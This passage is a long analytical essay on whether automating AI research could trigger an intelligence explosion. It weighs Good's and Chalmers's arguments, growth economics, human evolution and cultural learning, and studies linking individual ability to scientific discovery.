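# Historical Returns to Human Intelligence and the Prospect of Faster Technological Progress from Automated AI Research

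## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing computer systems that carry out intellectual tasks. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most new code at the leading AI companies. These companies want to automate the rest of the research too. If they succeed, AI progress might speed up, since each better system would also be a better researcher. The extreme version of this is called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research compress years of AI progress into months or less.

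Part of the case for expecting one rests on the past. Humans have vaccines and aircraft, chimpanzees have neither, and the obvious difference between the two species is intelligence. An open letter with more than 11,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives the thought in its boldest form: "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". If that is right, a large new supply of intelligence ought to bring a great deal more of what civilization offers, and some people expect it so fast that centuries of research would fit into days. Written out in steps, the inference runs like this:

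1. Intelligence produced large gains in the past: it gave humans the technology and wealth that other animals lack.
2. Machines can supply more intelligence than people can.
3. AI research is itself intellectual work, so sufficiently capable machines can do it.
4. AI systems can therefore improve AI, and the improved systems can improve it further.
5. The systems that come out of this process would speed up the rest of science and technology as well.

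A reader can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, or accept the fourth and doubt the fifth. There is also a gap between the start of the argument and its end, because step 1 concerns how far humans got over a very long time, while steps 4 and 5 concern how fast progress would be.

### Good's version and its weak joint

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. (Many quotations of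 the passage drop that condition; Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it.)

Good hedged on step 2 but took step 4 for granted. He said only that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but he treated the explosion afterwards as certain. He had done so for years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already written that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design a better one. The same passage asserts without argument that all the problems of science and technology would be handed over to the machines, which is step 5. Sixty years later, step 2 looks much more likely than it did to him, and most of the serious disagreement is about step 4.

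Step 4 might fail even if a machine smarter than its designers can design something smarter still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's reasoning tacitly relies on a repeated process, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. For this chain to produce an intelligence explosion, each machine must improve on its maker, and the improvements must stay large. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made this requirement explicit by restating Good's argument as a set of numbered premises. He considered the most crucial assumption to be a "proportionality thesis", on which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail, he wrote, if a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then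 2.5%, and so on.

In that example, every machine designs a smarter successor and the series never stops, yet the total compounded gain never exceeds about 22%. Everything Good explicitly assumed is true in this case, but there is no intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same point about his "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Good's argument also doesn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. Even if the gains hold up, a round could take an afternoon or a decade. Chalmers needed a separate premise to conclude that progress would be fast, which was that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. He also allowed "soon after" to mean "within decades". The generation time is the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build. Ord argues that it matters as much as the size of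 the improvements.

### One mind or many

"Intelligence" in step 1 covers both one person's ability to reason, learn and solve problems and the joint ability of many people who share knowledge. The joint ability can go far beyond that of any member, because each person starts from what others have already worked out. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and learning bots build virtual artefacts. Individual reasoning mattered a good deal for innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large, only partly connected, and could easily learn from one another. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, treat whole societies as "collective brains" whose rate of innovation depends on how many people are linked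 together, how faithfully they pass knowledge on and how varied their ideas are.

If that account is even half right, the open letter's sentence is misleading. Civilization is a product of human intelligence in the joint sense, so it doesn't follow that one very clever machine would repeat the achievement.

This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because AI systems could be numerous too. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading company's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. "More intelligence" in step 2 can therefore mean more workers, faster workers or smarter ones, and different evidence bears on each. Research effort is the total input to research in a period. It includes the people or AI systems doing the research, adjusted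 for speed and skill, and the equipment they use. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster a task or field advances when those working on it become somewhat more intelligent and all else stays the same. A field might gain a lot from doubling its workforce and little from having more able workers, or the other way round.

### Levels, rates and the things that slow them

Suppose a country's income is 100 and grows by 2% a year. An invention that lifts income to 110 but leaves growth at 2% raises the level of income. An invention that lifts growth from 2% to 4% raises the growth rate, and after a few decades it leaves the country far richer than the first invention would have. Claims about "faster growth" often fail to distinguish the two. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a quantity growing exponentially rises by ever larger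 amounts while its percentage growth stays constant. At 2% a year, it takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Here, acceleration means an increase in the percentage growth rate.

Diminishing returns and duplicated work commonly hold down the rate of progress. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as many of them may produce less than twice as much. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes economists who say the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. On those figures, an AI workforce would speed up growth only if it made research effort double in less than 13 years.

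The other is a bottleneck, a necessary part of the work that does not speed up with the rest and so limits how much faster the whole can go. For example, a ten-week project might involve nine weeks of coding and analysis and one week of waiting for an experiment to finish. If machines do the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of about five. Even if they do it instantly, the project still takes a week, so speeding up only that work cannot make the project more than ten times faster. Smarter researchers might find a way to do without the experiment, and much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over how often that happens.

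### Compute, efficiency and capability

The most discussed bottleneck in AI research is compute, the hardware available for training AI models, running experiments and running AI systems that do research. These three uses compete for the same hardware. Adding compute requires more chips, factories and power stations, and Chan and colleagues expect this to take years. Better software can be used in further research almost at once, so they focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

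Software progress has two aspects, algorithmic efficiency and capability. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute is needed to reach a given level of AI performance; it doubles when the compute needed halves. Capability is the range and difficulty of tasks a system can do. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match a basic performance measure of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. Training GPT-2 faster does not by itself make it more capable. A company can use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model, and usually does, but how much capability this adds is a separate question.

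Several mathematical models of an intelligence explosion track efficiency rather than intelligence, because efficiency is far easier to measure. Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows rapidly but their quality stays the same. He thinks this may be a fair lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

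Capability can also grow unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and the feedback loop can run on the narrow ones alone. AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less at medicine or management. Chalmers had argued more abstractly that an explosion in one ability increases another only to the extent that the two are correlated. So even if step 4 is true, step 5 needs separate evidence.

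### Three shapes of faster progress

"AI will speed up AI research" could describe at least three different futures. The invented figures below give the speed-up factor for each calendar year. This factor is the number of years of progress at the old pace that are made in that year, so a factor of 1 means no change.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
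| Self-sustaining acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Mathematical singularity | 1 | 1 | 2 | no finite figure | not defined |

A good tool provides a one-off speed-up. For example, researchers might work three times as fast as before but get no faster after that. In a field with diminishing returns, progress would probably then drift back down from three times its earlier rate, because the faster researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner.

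In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up even though compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. If a company doubles its hardware every year and its progress quickens, the added hardware may explain the speedup, so we learn little about whether AI's contributions to research could sustain it alone.

The singularity row follows a toy model published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and retold by Ord. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the design work. Then machines take over, and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next: two years, one year, six months, three months. These intervals add up to four years, by which time computing speed has passed every finite number. Hardly anyone expects this literally. Ord shows that it would require generation times to shrink quickly towards zero, which he considers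 highly unlikely because some steps in building an AI system will always take some minimum time. With such a floor, the rate of progress might go 1, 2, 4, 8 and then stay at 8 until progress neared some ceiling and slowed, which could still be an enormous change.

The terms are not standard. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the singularity, whereas Chan and colleagues mean years of progress in months, which a self-sustaining acceleration could deliver without progress ever becoming infinite. In the table, the singularity is the slowest of the three through year 3. More generally, Ord points out that returns over a finite period cannot establish whether a process will explode, so even excellent data from a few years at AI companies would not settle the question.

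### What different kinds of evidence can show

Human evolution is relevant to step 1 because it is the clearest case we have of a species whose mental abilities grew and whose technology then transformed its circumstances. But it is only one case, and individual brainpower and shared culture developed together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused this change.

Comparisons between more and less able people come closest to measuring the marginal returns to intelligence, but they cover only the human range, since nobody has observed a mind above it. Chalmers, defending his proportionality thesis, compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one point on a curve, taken from the very start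 of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It can't show that the returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The reply seems right, and it applies to nearly every comparison of this kind.

Economic history has more cases and longer runs of data. It can show what happened when populations and research effort grew, which is evidence about the effect of adding workers, though those workers were all human and much else changed at the same time. It also gives some sense of how often feedback loops have large effects. Tools have long helped people make better tools, but Robin Hanson, in *Fund UberTool?*, counts no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed world growth rates for long. Economists can use growth theory, which models such loops, to work out exactly which conditions would produce each row of the table, but they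 need data to tell whether those conditions hold.

Researchers have tried to settle that matter by estimating the returns to AI research. They use data from years when people did the research and compute was growing fast, then apply the results to a future in which machines do the research and compute might not grow at all. Measurements inside AI companies are more direct, but they describe today's systems working alongside people, and the companies keep much of the useful information private. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for research. Results from laboratory science and medicine are the best test of step 5, because ideas in those fields usually have to wait for experiments.

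The remaining kind of evidence is expert forecasts. Experts can weigh considerations that no dataset captures, but a survey of their opinions mostly summarises how they read the other evidence. Early forecasts also have a poor record. Good expected his machine before 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would arrive by 2021.

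## What human evolution shows about the returns to intelligence

Humans have brains about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and a human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans have landed on the Moon. The two lineages split only a few million years ago, so a fairly modest biological change seems to have led to an enormous technological one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out how far the size of that technological change can be used to measure the returns to extra brainpower.

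He put little weight on the fourfold difference in brain size. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, since organ size can change quickly under strong selection. Most of the difference between apes and humans must lie in how the brain processes information, which he called its algorithms.

Comparisons across species also suggest that the benefit of a bigger brain depends on its design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons by dissolving brains into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei. According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, a capybara's brain weighs 190 times as much as a mouse's but holds only 22 times as many neurons. A human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, also weighs 190 times as much as a marmoset's but holds 134 times as many neurons. On her account, early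 primates acquired a way of wiring the brain that kept neurons small, which made large brains useful tens of millions of years later. The anthropologist Robert Barton wants more data first, because she had studied only about a dozen primate species. Across 36 species, absolute brain size was also the best predictor of self-control, which researchers tested by seeing whether an animal would reach calmly around a transparent barrier for food. So bigger brains do seem to help the individual animal, though this task is far simpler than developing technology.

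### The argument from the growing brain

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how evolution divides the body's limited energy. All cells run on the same chemical fuel, so the body can use a spare unit of energy in the brain, the immune system or anywhere else. If an extra unit did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would shift energy towards the immune system until an extra unit helped equally in both.

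Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that the same thinking takes 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If an animal can already outwit its prey, more thought may be of little use, and its descendants should evolve smaller brains that use less energy. The same should happen if extra neurons add little to thought. But the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew. Better algorithms must have made a larger brain worth the extra energy, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to further thinking, and to further neurons, were not falling sharply.

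Returns to thinking can diminish a good deal while the brain still grows. Suppose an improvement doubles the amount of thinking an animal can do with each unit of energy. If its brain stays the same size, the animal thinks twice as much, and the next bit of thinking is worth less to it than before. The brain should grow if that bit is worth more than half as much as before, because extra energy for the brain then brings more benefit than it used to, and shrink if it is worth less than half as much. For example, if the benefit rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, an animal must think four times as much to benefit twice as much, but the brain would still grow.

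The argument also holds only if other things stayed roughly equal. If hominids found richer food, they could more easily meet the energy needs of a larger brain, whether or not its algorithms had improved.

Yudkowsky wrote that the growth in brain size tells us "very little quantitatively" about how much a larger brain adds when the algorithms stay the same. It is evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because human brains are not a hundred times as large as those of our ape-like ancestors. Difficult childbirth might have stopped brains from growing further even if the returns were still high. However, some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived giving birth to them, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in the very recent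 past, so the returns may have levelled off by then.

Natural selection also favours intelligence only to the extent that it leads to more offspring, and better thinking does not always do so. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had one child. A levelling off could therefore mean that bigger brains stopped producing better thought, or that better thought stopped producing more children. Only the first would be discouraging for efforts to build a better scientist.

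His other argument concerns time. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that improvements became much harder to find. He uses population genetics to answer the objection that selection on brains grew far stronger along the way and hid the rising difficulty. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do it. In a population of 500,000, an advantage of 3% gives a 6% chance and a time of 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. Hominid evolution would therefore have slowed drastically if each improvement had become much less valuable.

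Yudkowsky allows that sexual selection could be an exception. If everybody wanted the wittiest available mate, small mental advantages could have kept leading to many more offspring after they had stopped being much use for anything else. The economist Robin Hanson also raised a measurement problem in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Without some measure of how much better each species was than the last, a steady succession of new species doesn't imply a steady rate of improvement. Brain size is the obvious candidate, but Yudkowsky himself thinks most of what mattered was algorithms, which fossils don't preserve.

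### Brains for learning from other people

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that the 56 billion neurons added to the human brain over about two million years mainly helped people learn from others and pass knowledge on, rather than solve problems on their own. In their account, as groups came to know more, individuals who could absorb more of that knowledge did better, and larger brains in turn let the group's knowledge grow. Childhood lengthened to allow time for this learning.

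If they are right, Yudkowsky's inference still stands, but the returns to thinking held up because there was more and more worth learning. The growth of the brain would then be little evidence of what better algorithms would have done for a mind on its own.

This feedback is hard to start because brain tissue for learning from others is wasted if the others know nothing useful, as Henrich explained to Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He suggests that our ancestors overcame this problem because they already had large brains and free hands, lived in big groups on the savanna, and faced a climate that changed too fast for genetic evolution to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to stay useful. The difficulty of starting would explain why this kind of culture is so rare in other animals.

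Some of the evidence concerns intelligent people who lacked the right knowledge. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of an earlier book by Henrich retells his stories of European explorers marooned in unfamiliar places, who usually starved to death even though food was plentiful. Bitter cassava is a clearer case, because the crop spread without the knowledge of how to prepare it. South Americans had developed a long procedure for removing its cyanide. When the crop reached Africa, Henrich told Patel, people ate it without the full procedure and slowly poisoned themselves. These cases show that clever people can't quickly reinvent what a culture has worked out over centuries, but not that a less clever animal could have used the knowledge.

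In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues found that two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching somebody else. The news report *Is sharing the key to advanced society?* (2012) describes an experiment in which another team gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. The box had three stages, each building on the one before and releasing a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in about 30 hours, and no capuchin did, but many of the children reached it in a few hours. The children told one another what to do, copied one another and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

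The children had already spent years with people who talked to them, so part of their advantage was cultural. But the results don't suggest that better teaching is all that separates humans from other apes. *The cognitive bases of human tool use* (Vaesen, 2012) compared humans with other primates on nine mental capacities that matter for using tools, and found striking differences in eight. Some of these eight, such as the capacities for teaching and language, are necessary for culture to accumulate.

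### Group size and the Tasmanian case

If knowledge lives in groups, larger groups should have better technology. Henrich worked out why in a 2004 model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better than their teacher. In a population of *N* learners, the skill of the best person then changes in each generation by about

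β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α.

Suppose α is seven times β. A population of about 600 then just maintains the skill, and a smaller one gradually loses it. A population of 6,000 gains 2.3β per generation, and one of 60,000 gains 4.6β. Near the threshold, population size determines whether the skill improves or declines, but above it each tenfold increase in population adds only another 2.3β per generation.

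Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia after the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had far simpler tools than mainland Aboriginal people, and archaeologists later found that earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools that their descendants did not. Henrich argues that the island had too few learners to maintain the harder skills. Critics answer that people may have stopped making tools they no longer needed, and that the bone tools disappeared thousands of years after the island was cut off. The dispute is hard to settle because Tasmania is a single case.

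Comparisons of many societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. The anthropologist Mark Collard and colleagues have disputed that this pattern holds generally, because among hunter-gatherers the risk of running out of food often predicts toolkits better than population does. Henrich also told Patel that the Dorset people of the Arctic spread out, lost contact with one another and began losing technology before the Inuit displaced them. This example fits the model but has the same weakness as the Tasmanian case.

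Better-controlled data come from the United States between 1880 and 1940, though this is long after human origins. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite Winkler and colleagues, who found that more populous counties produced more patents per person, and that people with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Connected, varied groups therefore do seem to invent more, but it is much less certain how much of the prehistoric record this explains.

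The evidence from Neanderthals does not clearly support any side. Henrich told Patel that they had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and that DNA suggests Neanderthals lived in very small groups. He thinks the newcomers might have been less able individually, but says nobody knows what gave them their advantage. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability if the brain's algorithms matter as much as Yudkowsky believes.

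### Dividing the credit

Hanson holds a version of the cultural account in which the gap between humans and chimpanzees doesn't require a great leap in how brains work. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little for it to build on itself. Language let humans pass on knowledge precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, so a small difference between the species could have put humans over the threshold and left chimpanzees below it. Chimpanzees then couldn't copy what humans had learned, whereas societies that adopted farming and industry late could copy the pioneers and still made large gains.

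Hanson also argues that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase the population they could support, but made that number grow faster. He takes this as a sign that any change in brain design mattered mainly by helping innovations spread. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on estimates of populations from very long ago.

Yudkowsky gave the brain itself far more of the credit. Earlier in the exchange, he had argued that people take it for granted because it works unseen in the background. He wrote that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment wouldn't get you far. He guessed that one mental improvement had led to another: modelling other minds helped hominids to model their own, which helped language, which led to politics and made it more important to outwit rivals. Hanson attributed chimpanzees' failure to do even simple jobs in human society to their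 unwillingness to take orders, which most animals share. But that unwillingness can't fully explain chimpanzees' limits, because the chimpanzees at the puzzle box were working for food they wanted and still didn't build on one another's solutions.

Yudkowsky compares dividing credit among causes to dividing a portfolio's known total return between stocks and bonds, where the more came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds. On that view, any credit we give to large populations or writing can't also go to better brains. He then considers the objection that these factors depend on one another. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if a device could transfer skills directly between them, and no single human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity from scratch.

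The reply seems right, and it undermines the whole exercise. If technology depends on something like the product of brains, language and population, then removing any one of them leaves no technology, so each appears to deserve all the credit. Forecasting requires knowing how much more technology we would get by raising one factor from its current level. We can't learn this from human prehistory, because all three rose together.

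### Whether the gain could happen again

Even if better brains explain much of the gain, it might have been a one-off. As Hanson puts it, humans learned to save knowledge that had previously been lost with each death. Is there anything else we continually lose now that we could start to keep?

Yudkowsky gives an example in which most of the benefit of sharing knowledge comes from the first bit of sharing. If what counts is how much thinking a civilisation can pool, a thousand beings who share 1% of what they know might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might still lose to a hundred million who share 1%. He contrasts this with the printing press, which arrived long after speech and writing yet seems to have brought larger returns than either. He thinks it possible that humans are "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". Much else changed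 in Europe after printing, so the printing press is far from conclusive evidence, but it makes it harder to believe that better sharing could bring no further benefit.

Others think the one-time step was abstract thought. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that conceptual understanding was a step from zero to one, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a misleading guide to the gap between humans and future machines. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, so minds that have concepts can evidently still differ widely in what they do with them. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks humans have reached the ceiling, but the chimpanzee comparison could still mislead, since the differences among minds that have concepts might be far smaller than the difference between having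 concepts and lacking them.

Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate. They can't repeat the leap that humans made by acquiring culture, because they already have it. But they could make it much easier to copy skills. A person spends two decades learning from others, and much of a master's skill is lost when the master dies. This could plausibly be the continuing loss Hanson asks about. A company can duplicate a trained model exactly, with everything it has learned.

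In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α to zero, so even a tiny population would keep all its skills. But it also reduces β to zero, and β is the model's only source of improvement. Henrich told Patel that people often underestimate how much novelty comes from error. Identical copies would have to get new ideas through deliberate search or different experiences.

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a population can also be too connected, because everyone adopts an early solution before a better one has had time to develop. Electric cars, for example, made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900, but they largely vanished for a century after the Model T beat them on price and range in 1908. A million copies of one AI system, each immediately adopting the others' best idea, would be about as connected as a population can get, so they might invent much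 less than a million varied researchers would. Developers could restore some of the variety by training different models and letting groups of them work apart for a while, though ideas would then spread more slowly.

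## Whether more able people make more discoveries

Researchers can't use prehistory to separate the effect of better brains from that of richer cultures. But people alive at the same time share much of their culture and differ a lot in ability, so researchers can test some of them young and wait decades to see who makes discoveries. Testing them early matters because if researchers started with famous scientists and judged their ability in retrospect, the scientists' success would make them look brilliant.

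### Test scores and later work

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42. After adjusting for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications in the field and 4.3% more citations. Compounded over the 26 points between an average score and a perfect one, these differences amount to roughly twice as many publications and three times as many citations. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier ones.

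Some of that difference comes from career choice, since a contestant who becomes a banker publishes no mathematics. But medallists also outdid other people with doctorates in mathematics, including those from the ten leading departments, and the gap was widest for the highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. Only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the prize, however. At most four people win it every four years, so winning shows that someone came out ahead of their rivals but not by how much, and the ratio doesn't measure how much more gold medallists contributed to mathematics.

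The scores reflect both talent and practice, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate them. Enthusiasm could raise both a teenager's score and the chance of staying in mathematics, which would make ability look more important than it is. The contest format creates a bias in the opposite direction, because every problem has a known solution and contestants have only a few hours. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who avoided such problems in his teaching because he found them artificial and dependent on tricks. If he was right, the score is a noisy measure of research talent, which usually makes the link between talent and discoveries look weaker than it is.

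Opportunity also mattered a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Each gap is about as large as the gain from 13 extra points. Some contestants from low-income countries may have trained harder for the same score or cared less about mathematics as a career, but poor universities and the need to earn a living probably explain a good part of the difference.

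Psychologists have long argued over whether ability stops mattering above some threshold. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who took the SAT, a university entrance test, by age 13. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, describe more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of ability. More than 25 years after the test, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents and scientific publications.

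RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter and gives ratios of 3.56 for doctorates and 3.01 for patents. These are odds ratios, though the page presents them as ratios of probability. If 20% of the bottom quarter had doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter had them, a little over twice the share. The two kinds of ratio are closer for patents, which are rarer.

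The top 1% covers over a third of the range of ability, so the lack of a threshold within it is informative. The evidence is less consistent for the very highest scorers. Among 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 44% earned doctorates, 15% held patents and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme, the figures were 37%, 9% and 4.3%. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) reports that 4.1% of two cohorts from the top 1% in mathematics had earned tenure at a major research university. The tenure rate for the top 1 in 10,000 was therefore nearly double this in the first group and about the same in the second. The groups also differed in age and in how they qualified.

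The early test may itself have contributed to later success by getting children into better schools and universities. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Within each group, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so credentials can't explain the whole link. Encouragement might explain some of it. The psychologist Dona Matthews told Nature (2016) that labelling children gifted or ungifted can undermine their motivation, and that such tests miss many able children, especially in poor and rural districts.

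People can also be more able in different ways. In a subgroup of 563 participants, those who later obtained patents had tended to do better on spatial tests than on verbal ones, while those who published in the humanities had tended to do better on verbal tests. Someone can therefore be exceptional in one ability but ordinary in the ability that matters for a given kind of discovery.

Finland offers a much broader sample, because most young men there take an intelligence test during military service. VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors* matched the men's scores for reasoning about shapes and patterns to patent records and to their parents' income. The highest scorers were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men with middling scores. The link held up in comparisons of brothers close in age, which remove much of the influence of family. The article estimates that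 the chance of inventing would rise by 183% if everyone scored in the top tenth, but by only about 30% if everyone had a father in the top tenth by income.

The chance of inventing rises more steeply towards the top percentiles of intelligence, partly because percentiles there are further apart in IQ. Going from the 50th to the 51st percentile takes less than 0.4 of an IQ point, while going from the 98th to the 99th takes about 4. The curve would bend sharply upwards even if each IQ point added the same amount to the chance of inventing, so not all of the steepening is evidence of increasing returns to intelligence.

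Ability and background also reinforced each other. Having a rich father rather than one in the poorest fifth would raise a top-scoring son's chance of inventing more than three times as much as an average-scoring son's. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1.45 million Finns, used the distance from parents' homes to the nearest university to isolate the effect of parents' education. It found that parents' education substantially raised a child's chance of inventing, and that a school reform weakened this effect. Only 1.2% of the men in that study were inventors. Even at five or six times the usual rate, probably more than nine in ten of the highest scorers never patented anything.

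### When a leading scientist disappears

These studies count what each person produced, not how much faster a field advanced because of them. A brilliant scientist might make colleagues more productive, or might make discoveries that somebody else would have made a year later. Sudden deaths and political dismissals help test both possibilities, because they remove able people for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

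*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% relative to that of similar scientists, and it stayed down. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the data, so the total loss was equivalent to the output of two to four co-authors. Output fell more among co-authors who worked on topics closely related to the star's, and among those whose stars had been heavily cited. It fell no more than average among co-authors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency. These patterns suggest that the stars had been supplying ideas rather than access to funding.

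The Nazi government dismissed between 13 and 18% of German university researchers in 1933 and 1934, according to Onozuka (2012), a Japanese review of Fabian Waldinger's work. Many of them were better than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes. Some departments lost more than half their members, while others lost nobody. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) compares the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, and finds no sign that losing colleagues in their department made them less productive, even when those colleagues were outstanding. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds that professors depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, and that doctoral students did worse where faculty quality had fallen. Able scientists therefore seem to help the people they write with and train, but not everyone in their department.

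*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected the narrow subfields they had worked in. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those subfields, but everyone else published 8.6% more, and within five years the increase had offset the decline. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on more recent research. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure during that person's lifetime.

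So the same person can raise the output of collaborators and discourage good work by others. The return to ability is therefore smaller for a field than for an individual, at least in established parts of the life sciences. But the study doesn't show that stars are dispensable. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, which may have lost what these subfields gained. The typical star was also about 61 at death and had already published most of their ideas, so the results are weak evidence of what would have happened if that person had never become a scientist.

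### Kasparov against the World

Several people may be able to replace a star in a field, and a 1999 chess game gives a rough test of whether enough weaker players can always replace a stronger one. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played a "World Team" over the internet and won after four months and 62 moves. More than 50,000 people took part in the team at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and another master advised it. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into anything.

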